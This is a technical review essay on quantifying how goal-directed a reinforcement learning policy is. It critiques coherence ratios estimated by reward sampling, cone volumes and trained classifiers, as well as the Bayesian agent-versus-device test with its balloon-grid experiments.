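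Each random reward function here yields a number between 0 and 1, so the standard error after n draws is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 draws, whether the MDP has two states or 500. Each draw still requires solving an MDP, but every draw informs the estimate, whereas counting how often one policy in a million appears gives a zero on nearly every draw.

POWER describes a state, though, whereas G describes a policy. The natural counterpart for a policy would be its average return over random reward functions, which is just as easy to estimate but uninformative. Turner and colleagues write a policy's return as the sum of the state rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of visits to that state. The cleaner that goes to the kitchen and stays there earns, on average over the two starting rooms, 9.5 times the kitchen's reward plus 0.5 times the hall's. If every reward is as likely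 to be positive as negative, this sum averages zero, as it does for every other policy.

The average shortfall from the optimum doesn't distinguish between policies either. The average optimum doesn't depend on the policy being scored, and each policy's own average is zero, so every policy has the same average shortfall. POWER avoids this problem because it takes the best policy for each reward function before averaging.

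Turner and colleagues mostly prove comparisons by symmetry rather than by sampling. Suppose that the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same roles. Swapping the rewards of matching states then turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. In the flat, swapping the rooms proves that the two policies that each settle in one room have equal scores. Such arguments give rankings but no numbers, and they work only where the environment has the right symmetry.

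### The volume of a cone

Counting makes no use of the simple shape of the set of rewards for which a policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), characterises this set as a step towards inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Niekum (2018), restates the result as a list of linear inequalities. In every state, the policy's action must be worth at least as much as any other action, if the agent follows the policy afterwards. Because the policy is fixed, both sides of each inequality are weighted sums of the rewards.

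In the flat, staying put is optimal if two inequalities hold:

reward for staying in the kitchen ≥ (1 − γ) × reward for leaving the kitchen + γ × reward for staying in the hall

reward for staying in the hall ≥ (1 − γ) × reward for leaving the hall + γ × reward for staying in the kitchen

As γ approaches 1, the two conditions together come to require that the two rewards for staying be equal. The volume of the set of suitable rewards shrinks to zero, which is why the score in the table drops from 1 to 0.12 to 0.

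Multiplying a solution of such inequalities by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. The solutions therefore form a convex cone with its tip at zero. Reward functions with every reward between −1 and 1 form a cube, and P(π | URS) is the fraction of that cube inside the cone. With 10 states and 4 actions, the cube has 40 dimensions, 30 inequalities define each cone, and the average cone fills about a millionth of the cube.

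Testing whether a random point lies in a given cone takes 30 sums, which is much less computation than solving an MDP. Brown and Niekum describe an earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes that uses this test to choose demonstrations for teaching a robot. The demonstrations should rule out as many reward functions as possible, so the method draws random points from the cube and counts how many land in the cone. But measuring a cone that fills a millionth of the cube takes 10^8 draws.

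Brown and Niekum note that computing such volumes exactly is #P-hard in general, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They add that plain random sampling fails in high dimensions, and their own teaching method does not use volumes.

An approximate volume is much easier to get. In 1989 Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan presented a randomised algorithm that approximates the volume of a convex body to any chosen precision in time that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. Algorithms of this kind estimate a tiny volume in stages. For instance, we could loosen all of a cone's inequalities until the whole cube satisfies them, then tighten them in steps so that about half of the remaining volume survives each step. A modest sample is enough to estimate each fraction, and the product of the fractions is the volume.

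It takes about 20 halvings to reach a fraction of one millionth. With 2,000 independent points per halving, the product of the estimated fractions has an error of about 10%, and the whole estimate takes 40,000 points, where counting would need 10^8 draws. For the same error, an average policy in Taxi would need about 1,290 halvings and 170 million points, where counting would need 10^391 draws.

It is hard to draw independent points from inside a thin shape. Hit-and-run sampling, a standard method, starts at a point in the shape, picks a random direction, jumps to a random place along that line within the shape, and repeats. Brown and Niekum warn that these chains must run for a long time to mix well, and that they only work if the shape has an interior. Taxi has 3,000 dimensions if every action in every state gets its own reward, so the walks would take up most of the computing time. Putting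 the rewards on states reduces this to 500 dimensions but creates ties, because driving into a wall and attempting an illegal pickup both leave the taxi where it is. Policies that differ only in such choices have the same cone and must share its volume. The method also needs the complete policy and the exact transition probabilities. None of this looks like a serious obstacle for MDPs with 10 states.

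Nobody seems to have used this method to compute G, although researchers who infer rewards from behaviour work with the same volumes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of the cone, so a smaller volume is better for its purposes. On this view, a high coherence ratio has a drawback, because the more reward functions a policy suits, the less its behaviour reveals about which one the agent is maximising.

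Larian and colleagues also compare two grid worlds with the same two kinds of cell and the same true reward but different layouts. Optimal behaviour in one is compatible with a strictly larger set of rewards than in the other. Similarly, the volume that G measures depends on both the layout and the agent.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, come closest to G itself. For every deterministic policy, they define the volume of the rewards between −1 and 1 that make it optimal, which is P(π | URS) up to a constant factor. They want to guess an expert's reward from demonstrations alone, and they hold that a neutral prior should make every deterministic policy equally likely. A uniform prior over rewards does not, so they call it biased and construct others that give every policy the same volume. Under such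 a prior, every policy has a coherence ratio of exactly 1. URS can therefore measure coherence only if there is some reason to think that real goals are distributed roughly as URS samples them, and uniform sampling is not itself such a reason.

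## Can a trained classifier replace the count?

Most policies are too rare to count, so Xu and Rivera estimate the coherence ratio G with a classifier. They train it on a mix of policies from uniform reward sampling (URS) and uniform policy sampling (UPS) to predict which method produced each policy, then convert its predictions into ratios.

### From guesses to ratios

Suppose we toss a coin for every policy we generate, using URS on heads and UPS on tails. Let p be the probability that a given policy π came from URS. The coin makes the two samplers equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

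p = P(π | URS) / [P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)]

The probability that π came from UPS, 1 − p, has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other leaves

p / (1 − p) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = G(π)

In the two-room flat with rewards on rooms, a cleaner that goes to the kitchen and stays there has p = 2/3, so its score is 2. URS never produces a cleaner that stays in whichever room it starts in, so that cleaner's p and score are both 0.

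The classifier learns p from labelled examples. Its usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label, averaged over all examples. This loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the true p, so it can learn p without anyone computing the probability of any policy. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well it has learned p, because both samplers often produce the same policies. Even a perfect classifier would be right only 75% of the time in the flat with rewards on rooms, and about 61% of the time with rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9.

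A count gives no information about a policy that never appeared, but a classifier can score that policy by its resemblance to policies that did. The score's reliability depends on which resemblances the classifier has learned to use.

Statisticians call this problem density-ratio estimation. *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* (Awaya, Xu and Ma, 2025) describes using a classifier for it as a widespread "trick". *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) lists three reasons the learned ratio is only approximate: the data are finite, training does not fully exploit them, and a network of fixed size usually cannot express the true ratio.

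*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) mentions three standard checks: calibration, agreement between separately trained classifiers, and reweighting. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the policies to which it gives p = 0.8 came from URS. To check by reweighting, we would weight each UPS policy by its estimated score and see whether the weighted sample looks like a sample from URS. In particular, the estimated scores of UPS policies should average about 1, because the true scores do.

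### When the two groups are too easy to tell apart

If p = 0.99, the score is 99, and if p = 0.999, it is 999. When the true value is 0.999, a classifier that outputs 0.99 raises its average loss on such policies by only about 0.007, while pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore does little to correct a tenfold error in G. We would need about a thousand such policies to notice the error, enough to see whether UPS had supplied ten of them or one.

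Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. When two distributions lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even if its estimate of the density ratio is badly wrong. In their example, one distribution is a million times narrower than the other and the classifier has a single adjustable parameter, yet 10,000 samples leave the estimate far off. Each time the sample size was multiplied by the same factor, the error fell by only the same small amount. They found that the problem starts when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

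For URS and UPS, this divergence is the average of ln G over URS policies, so 20 nats corresponds to a typical score of about 500 million. The divergence cannot exceed ln N, where N is the number of policies. This limit is 13.9 nats with 10 states and 4 actions, which is safely below 20, but it is 896 nats in Taxi.

The error can go in either direction. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) describes two bell curves so far apart that every sample from one is positive and every sample from the other is negative. A logistic classifier, which applies a weighted sum to its inputs and converts the result into a probability, can then always lower its loss by increasing its weight. The weight therefore grows without limit, although the true value is finite. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the curves.

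Stopping the training early shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Boosted classifiers add many small decision trees one after another. Awaya and colleagues point out that these classifiers stay close to their starting value because they learn slowly and stop before the loss reaches its minimum. With equal sample sizes, that starting value is a ratio of 1. If the training policies are fully separable, the reported G therefore depends largely on when training stops.

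One way to avoid huge numbers is to compare URS with an equal mixture of URS and UPS. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends a ratio like this, which cannot exceed 2, and estimates it without a classifier because classifiers can be severely biased when the groups overlap poorly. For policies, this ratio is 2p. It is stable, but it turns scores of 99 and 999 into 1.98 and 1.998. As a simple check, *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the estimated log ratios of both groups as histograms. If the histograms don't overlap, the two groups probably share too little for the ratios to mean much.

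Better classifiers can't remove the problem entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can guarantee from a small sample that a divergence is large without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose we have 50 URS policies and want to compare URS with uniform sparsity sampling (USS), which rewards only a few states or transitions. Even if we knew the exact probability of every policy under USS, we could almost never certify an average log ratio above ln 50 (about 3.9 nats), which corresponds to a typical ratio of 50.

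Comparing URS with UPS is easier in one respect, because UPS gives every policy the known probability 1/N. We could train a model to predict the actions of URS policies state by state, then multiply the probability it gives a whole policy by N. McAllester and Stratos note that their limit does not apply to upper bounds on entropy computed from a model's loss on fresh samples. Here, such an upper bound would give a lower bound on the average of ln G over URS policies, without needing random policies or a classifier. It would not guarantee the score of any single policy.

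### Features and unfamiliar policies

Many classifiers take a few features of a policy as input rather than the whole policy. They estimate the ratio of how common those features are under URS to how common they are under UPS, which equals the average G of all policies that share them. Suppose the only input to a classifier for the flat is whether the cleaner stays in the kitchen once it is there. Half of URS policies do this and so do half of UPS policies, so all four policies score 1. With rewards on rooms, their true scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Choi and colleagues prove that a reversible change of representation preserves the ratio, but reducing a policy to a short list of features is not reversible.

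A logistic classifier can fail even when it sees the whole policy, because it adds up a separate contribution from each action. In the flat, neither the cleaner's action in the kitchen nor its action in the hall is informative on its own. Only the combination is, since a cleaner that stays in one room must leave the other. The best logistic classifier therefore gives p = 1/2 to all four policies, however much data it has.

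The policies we most want to score are also unlike the training examples, because they come from trained agents and not from either sampler. In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) study this situation, in which someone estimates the ratio of two distributions from samples and then averages its logarithm over a third. They prove that, even if the third distribution is known exactly, any confidence interval valid for all distributions has a minimum width that grows as the third distribution gets farther from the other two. A particular classifier may still do better than the worst case, but we can't tell from its loss on URS and UPS policies. Amalanshu and colleagues reduced the error on their benchmarks by including samples from the third distribution in training, which here would mean adding trained agents.

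### Intermediate baselines

Xu and Rivera foresaw that UPS might be too easy to distinguish from a more goal-directed sampler. They propose to split a ratio into steps, for example

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

Each factor gets its own classifier with a harder task, so the classifier's outputs stay further from 0 and 1. Other proposed samplers might lie between UPS and USS. Uniform value sampling gives every state a random long-term value, picks a reward function consistent with those values, and takes an optimal policy for it. Knowing the values makes this policy easy to find. Another option draws a random trajectory and then a reward function that makes that trajectory optimal.

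Rhodes and colleagues turned the same idea into a general method. They build a chain of intermediate datasets by gradually blending samples from the two original datasets, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. In their peaked example, this gave an almost perfect estimate from the same 10,000 samples with which the single classifier had failed. For policies, we could take the actions in some states from a URS policy and the rest from a random one, changing the proportions at each link. The divergences of the links then add up to the total, so at 20 nats per link Taxi could need about 45 links. If each link overestimated its ratio by 10%, the product would be more than 70 times too high.

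Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, found a further weakness. Each classifier in the chain trains on two neighbouring datasets, but the product is reliable only if all the classifiers are accurate for the same policy. In a test with two well-separated bell curves and three intermediate steps, every classifier was accurate on its own training data but wrong on samples from the two original curves. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments.

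Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to choose among all the distributions, and estimate the ratio between the two end distributions from the difference between its scores for them. Their method requires intermediate distributions that overlap with both ends. For policies, a single classifier would learn to distinguish UPS, URS, USS and any distributions in between, and every training policy would help it estimate every ratio.

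*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) still treats the density chasm as unsolved, and it also uses a path of intermediate distributions. Such paths make training easier, but Amalanshu and colleagues stress that the difficulty of judging a policy from elsewhere remains.

### Ten thousand small environments

Xu and Rivera first tested the classifier on 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. Every action led to one fixed next state, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. They solved half of the MDPs for a random reward function and gave the other half random policies. Each MDP supplied one labelled policy, so the classifier had to learn what optimal policies have in common across environments.

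They tried logistic regression and a small neural network with three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | What they contain |
|---|---|
| Raw description | The policy, all the transitions and the discount factor |
| Loops | For each starting state, how many steps the policy takes to enter a repeating cycle, and how long the cycle is |
| Options | Whether the policy takes a self-loop in each state, and how many next states are available from the states it reaches |

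Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by the number of available next states and then the distance to a cycle. Policies were less likely to be optimal if they had more self-loops and more likely if they kept more next states available. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

The self-loop result makes sense because a random policy takes a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states, while an optimal policy rarely takes several. An agent that can reach the better of two states to stay in has no reason to stay in the worse one. For the same reason, staying put in both rooms of the flat scores only 0.12 at γ = 0.9.

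Xu and Rivera think these results link their measure to power-seeking, because Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open. But Xu and Rivera chose the features with that work in mind, and the labels recorded which policies were optimal. The experiment therefore confirms that optimal policies in such MDPs tend to have these features. It doesn't show that the classifier ranks individual policies correctly, because two policies with equal numbers of self-loops and options can have very different scores.

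No classifier could reliably tell USS from URS, and Xu and Rivera concluded that their features and architectures were insufficient. Another possible explanation is that the two samplers hardly differ here. USS as they defined it rewards half of the transitions on average, and only one draw in four rewards a quarter of them or fewer. If the samplers produce nearly the same policies, the true ratio is close to 1 and even a good classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart. The test can't show whether the classifiers failed for this reason or because they were too weak.

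### Two experiments with a taxi

Xu and Rivera considered Taxi too complex for exact optimal policies, so they approximated URS and USS with Q-learning. This method uses trial and error to estimate the value of every action in every state, and stores the estimates in a Q-table. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

This changes what the labels mean, because a URS policy is now whatever Q-learning produces in a given number of episodes. Such a policy may carry traces of the training method. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) found strong traces of this kind in neural networks. In *Classifying the classifier*, they trained about 16,000 networks and found that other networks could recognise properties of the training set-up from a short run of consecutive weights.

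A policy gives a classifier less information than a set of weights does, but in Taxi it can still contain an obvious clue to how it was produced. About a fifth of Taxi's 500 states can never occur in play, so learning never changes their entries in the table. If the table starts with zeros, the learned policy takes the same default action in all of these states, while a random policy's actions vary. A classifier could then use these states to separate URS from UPS without learning anything about goals.

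As a precaution, Xu and Rivera showed the classifier only the policies, because Q-tables from sparse rewards had much smaller entries than those from URS. In half of the training sets, they also included policies from Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations.

An earlier version of the experiment, which Xu described in a forum post, gave encouraging results, but the later version in the paper did not reproduce them. Both versions used 50 Q-tables from a sparse sampler and 50 from URS, and trained graph neural networks, which take account of how states connect. Both reached a test loss below 0.2, meaning the networks typically gave the right label a probability of about 82%.

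| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sparse sampler puts rewards | Only on states that end an episode | On a random 1% of all states |
| Training of each labelled policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Agents trained on Taxi's normal reward | Resemble the sparse sampler, but less so beyond about 10,000 episodes | Resemble URS, however long they train |
| The same agents with 70 to 80 actions scrambled | Lower rating | About the same rating |

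The scrambling was meant to make the taxi drive in circles, which would violate a consistency condition proposed by the researcher John Wentworth. A measure of coherence should arguably detect this violation. In the earlier experiment the measure did detect it, and the ratings seemed to match intuition. The paper describes its own generalisation tests as inconclusive.

The choice of sparse sampler probably explains much of the difference. Taxi normally gives a reward of 20 for delivering the passenger, which ends the episode, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. In the earlier experiment, the sparse rewards also came only at the end of an episode, so both kinds of agent had reason to steer towards an ending, which a scrambled agent that drives in circles never reaches. In the later experiment, an agent could reach a rewarded state and collect the reward repeatedly.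 Xu and Rivera suggest that normal taxi agents look different because they can earn their large reward only once. But the length of training also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Further tests suggest that the later classifiers mostly measured how often the taxi stays where it is. Xu and Rivera swapped north with south, east with west, and pick-up with drop-off. The taxi then always drove in the opposite direction, but the ratings did not change. In normal agents, they also replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi in place with actions that moved it. They expected this to make the agents look less coherent, since an agent rewarded for its state should tend to stay in a good one, but the classifiers rated them even more strongly as URS.

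The classifiers that compared URS with UPS had the numerical trouble described above. To avoid it, Xu and Rivera gave the normal taxi agents only ten episodes of training in one test, and the classifiers still rated them as strongly URS. At Taxi's usual limit of 200 steps per episode, ten episodes allow at most 2,000 steps, too few to try each of the table's 3,000 entries, so these agents can't have learned to deliver passengers. They may well have learned to avoid illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, which carry the largest penalties and leave the taxi in place. A classifier that separates policies by how often the taxi stays in place would then rate these agents far above random policies.

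The falling ratings in the earlier experiment also suggest that the classifier was responding to marks of training. The labelled policies had trained for 1,000 episodes, and the ratings of normal agents began to fall at about 10,000, although more practice should not make an agent less coherent. If a classifier works only for agents with a similar amount of training, scoring a large system would require many examples of systems trained about as much. Ratings in the later experiment did not fall in this way, but they were already close to zero.

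The ensembles make the later ratings look more certain than they are. Xu and Rivera averaged about 40 classifiers and drew error bars from the differences between them. These error bars reflect the variation from retraining, but not the uncertainty from having only 100 labelled policies or from any clue that all the classifiers share. The ensemble also included every classifier with a test loss below 0.6, although guessing gives 0.69, and choosing classifiers by their test loss makes that loss an optimistic estimate of the loss on new policies. In one set of runs, classifiers with losses of about 0.5 rated the tree-search policies below the Q-table policies they came from, whereas classifiers with lower losses rated the two about equally. Changing the sparsity of the rewards also changed every group's ratings.

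*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) disputes the premise that sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness, citing a related experiment by Xu and Rivera on language models. The taxi results support this objection. A normal taxi agent pursues one clear goal, yet the later classifiers grouped it with agents trained on hundreds of unrelated rewards.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness in Taxi, so a surprising rating may mean that either the classifier or the intuition is wrong. The 10-state MDPs do allow a check on the classifier's estimates of the ratio itself, because the volume of each policy's cone of rewards gives its G independently of any classifier. Comparing the two on a few hundred policies would show how far off the estimates are.

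## Can a short list of goals stand in for all of them?

Orseau and colleagues used a list of four goals to judge whether an object moving around a small grid is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. With only four goals, random draws and a classifier are unnecessary. Their method scores one observed run, whereas the coherence ratio scores a complete policy.

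Each side predicts the run with a mixture, a weighted average over all its hypotheses. Let M_g be the probability that the agent mixture gives to the observed actions, and M_d the probability from the device mixture. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The coherence ratio makes a similar comparison, and Xu and Rivera describe their random policies as a rough substitute for the device mixture.

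### The ideal mixtures

In the ideal version, the device mixture contains every program that outputs probabilities for the next action, weighted by a form of the Solomonoff prior. If a program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, the mixture gives the observed actions at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that program does, however long the run. The agent mixture weights reward functions by length in the same way, and no program can compute either mixture.

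A second problem would remain even with more computing power, because the device side includes an interpreter, a program that reads the description of a goal, plans for it and outputs the best action. If the interpreter is c bits long, we can rewrite any agent as a device that is c bits longer. The evidence can then never favour the agent side by more than 2^c to 1, however many observations we make. The size of c depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in planner, c is close to zero, so no behaviour could be strong evidence for an agent.

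Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the speed prior for devices, which also gives a program less weight the longer it runs. The interpreter then loses weight for the time it spends planning, but the agent side still has no penalty for planning time. Since every behaviour fits some reward function, everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ.

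Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, calls this correction ad hoc. Nothing in the theory singles out a factor of two, and the penalty applies to ordinary goals as well as contrived ones. A natural goal that takes 20 bits to state loses another 20 bits, which multiplies the odds against it by about a million.

Shimi could not think of a case where the correction fails, but there seems to be one if a goal's weight depends only on its length. An example is a 50-bit program that needs 2^100 steps to choose its actions, when each doubling of running time halves a device's weight. The program's weight as a device is 2^−150. The goal "do what this program does" is only slightly longer than 50 bits, so its weight is not far below 2^−100. The agent description therefore gets much more weight than the device description, even though the goal is just a copy of the program.

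### Four balloons and 24 contexts

The experiments use much simpler mixtures. An experimenter steers a triangle around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The mixture has one goal per balloon, all weighted equally. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. Solving the MDP once per goal gives the best moves from every cell, and these four solutions are reused in every run.

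Agents can make mistakes. With probability 1 − ε an agent takes a best action, choosing evenly if there are several, and with probability ε it takes one of the others. Orseau and colleagues treat every ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely and integrate over it, which gives an exact formula. For a run of T moves, of which T₊ were best, and with a single best move at every step, it reduces to

P(actions | goal) = (1/3)^(T − T₊) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T₊)]

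Here C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ moves out of T, and the factor 1/3 appears because an agent that makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong moves. A perfect run of 20 moves gets a probability of 1/21, compared with (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion, under random guessing.

A device's move depends on its context, which is what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 contexts and 4^24 deterministic rules, about 280 trillion. The mixture also covers noisy versions of these rules, but averaging over all of them needs only a table of counts. If a context has come up n times, and a certain move followed k times, the mixture gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) next time. Each move therefore starts at 1/4 in a new context, and the predictions improve as the context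 recurs.

Orseau and colleagues also allowed for changes of goal, which the psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues had found to be common in people. They used a switching prior, under which the agent drops its current goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the agent never switches, this prior lowers the probability of the run by a factor of at most t + 1. The switching prior did not combine well with the integral over ε, so they replaced the integral with an average over 50 fixed values.

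### Six runs

The table gives the negative log likelihood of each run (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the whole sequence of moves), so lower values are better.

| Run | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 300 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
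| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 100 billion to 1 for device |
| Changing goal midway, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

To convert a gap into odds, we raise e to its power. For the straight run the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, and e^6.85 is about 940. (For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues print a gap of 17.24, which does not match their own likelihoods. The correct gap is 25.46, and the verdict is the same.)

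All six verdicts are what most people would expect, but this is weak evidence because the experimenters chose the runs and steered the triangle themselves. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the method's verdicts with human judgements, but had not yet done so.

The odds do not measure how close a run is to optimal. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gets odds about a hundred times higher than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it is longer and the device mixture predicts it poorly. The quantity ε tracks closeness to optimal behaviour, but the calculation averages over it.

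The probability of "device" can also be high when the device mixture predicts poorly. On the 100 random moves, guessing each direction with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. The random walk counts as a device only because the agent mixture does slightly worse than the device mixture. On the run in circles, guessing would score 34.7. The agent mixture does worse than chance there too, while the device mixture does far better.

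The run with a change of goal shows how much can depend on a single modelling choice. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before it arrives. Without the switching prior, the agent mixture scores 92.14, and the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues report that switching makes little difference in the other five runs, so including it everywhere would be reasonable. But an observer who had not thought to include it would have confidently mistaken the triangle for a device.

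### What the list leaves out

The wall-following triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues mention this description and consider a reactive rule simpler, but their calculation never compared the two because "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals. The score of 45.55 shows only that wall-following is a poor way to reach a balloon.

A longer list also has a drawback, because more goals must share the same total weight. With 3,800 equally weighted goals instead of four, the magenta balloon's weight would be about 950 times smaller. If none of the new goals predicted the straight run, the odds in favour of an agent would fall from 940 to 1 to about even. The odds would still favour an agent if the list had one goal for every cell of a small grid, but not if it covered every combination of rewards.

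Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely the list divides the goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a mouse that might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry, and finds no general way to decide which. In the grid, replacing the single magenta goal with nine variants, such as reaching the balloon before a certain step, would raise its share of the prior from 1/4 to 3/4.

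Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to the whole approach in *Discovering Agents*. One is that there is nothing to compress in very simple settings, because every policy already has a short description. The two-room flat is an example. Suppose the cleaner starts in the hall, goes to the kitchen and stays there for the rest of a run of n steps. With one goal per room, and the current room as the device's context, M_g is 1/(n + 1) and M_d is 1/(2n). The odds for an agent are therefore 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2 to 1, however long the cleaner stays.

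Half of that small advantage comes from the hypothesis that the cleaner wants to be in the hall but always does the opposite. The calculation allows this because ε can be as high as 1, so an agent that reliably avoids its goal fits as well as one that reliably pursues it. The effect is weaker with four directions, since avoiding a balloon leaves three possible moves.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only a system's behaviour, so it may count something as an agent when that behaviour is optimal by accident. Their example is a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The same problem arises with a ball rolling down a corridor in the grid. If the ball rolls 25 cells in a straight line towards a balloon, the device mixture gives the run a probability of 1/3,276, because it has to learn the probabilities of four moves from scratch. The agent mixture gives at least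 1/104, because it only has to learn ε and which of four balloons is the goal. The method therefore favours classifying the ball as an agent by more than 30 to 1.

"Discovering Agents" proposes defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A ball rolling towards a balloon would stay on course if someone moved the balloon, but a mouse that learned its cheese had been moved would go after it. Testing this requires experiments on the system, since a recording of one run can't show what would have happened otherwise. Under this definition, a trained neural network with fixed weights generally isn't an agent, because it can't adapt, but the training process that produced it is.

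In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. Every deterministic behaviour is then uniquely optimal for some choice of beliefs and goal. The proof, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, constructs an imaginary world where the first departure from the system's real behaviour ends all further chance of success. Kosoy's score has to penalise the same kind of belief in disaster.

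McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the 2018 method. It means that optimality alone cannot separate agents from devices, so any separation has to come from the list of goals and the weights. It does not contradict the grid experiments, where the map is known and only four goals are allowed. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their imaginary worlds would rarely help explain a real agent, and that their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another.

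Shimi raises a different problem with allowing every reward function. If all outcomes get the same reward, every action is optimal, so he expects this trivial goal to win every time. But an agent with four equally good moves picks each with probability 1/4, so the goal predicts no better than guessing and would not win every time. He makes the same complaint about rewards that are constant except in one state, though the balloon goals are of this kind and give definite predictions from almost every cell.

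His objection about mistakes is more serious. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is trying to win, and will lose through misjudgements that don't resemble random moves. In the ε-greedy model, every wrong move is equally likely, whether it wastes one step or ruins the whole plan. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues does allow an agent to learn and to have an imperfect picture of the world, which could account for some systematic errors, but in the experiments the agents plan with the true map.

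Shimi also thinks the baseline is misnamed. Orseau and colleagues present devices as a version of Dennett's physical stance, but a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" seems closer to the design stance. On that reading, the calculation is the same, but the odds compare a goal with a simple behavioural rule and don't measure how well physics would predict the same run.

### A continuous space of goals

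Without a list, the sum over goals becomes an integral over all reward functions. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior over these functions and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them the observed actions support. Orseau and colleagues describe their method as a version of this approach that outputs a probability of agency instead of a reward function.

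To compare two reward functions, we multiply each one's prior by the probability of the actions under it, and any common factor cancels. Comparing agents with devices is harder because it requires the marginal likelihood M_g, which is the average of P(actions | goal) over the whole prior and does not cancel.

The obvious way to estimate the average over all goals is to draw some from the prior, solve the MDP for each and average the results. Suppose that one goal in a million makes every move of a 20-step run the single best move, and that all other goals predict the moves no better than guessing. The goals that fit give the run a probability of 1/21, so the true average is about one in 21 million. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 draws will contain none of the goals that fit, and the estimate is then about 52,000 times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases it is usually about 100 times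 too high, which makes the estimate right on average over many attempts.

Such an error could easily reverse the conclusion. If the device mixture gave the same run a probability of one in 4 billion, the correct odds would be about 190 to 1 in favour of an agent, but the typical estimate would give odds of about 275 to 1 in favour of a device.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually draws goals from the posterior instead, where nearly all of them fit the run. The harmonic mean estimator reuses these draws by averaging 1/P(actions | goal) over them and taking the reciprocal. In this example, only about one posterior draw in 52,000 does not fit. About five times in six, a sample of 10,000 contains no such draw, and the estimate is then 1/21, a million times too high. One cannot tell from the draws that the fitting goals were rare in the prior, so two standard estimates of the same quantity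 typically differ by a factor of about 50 billion.

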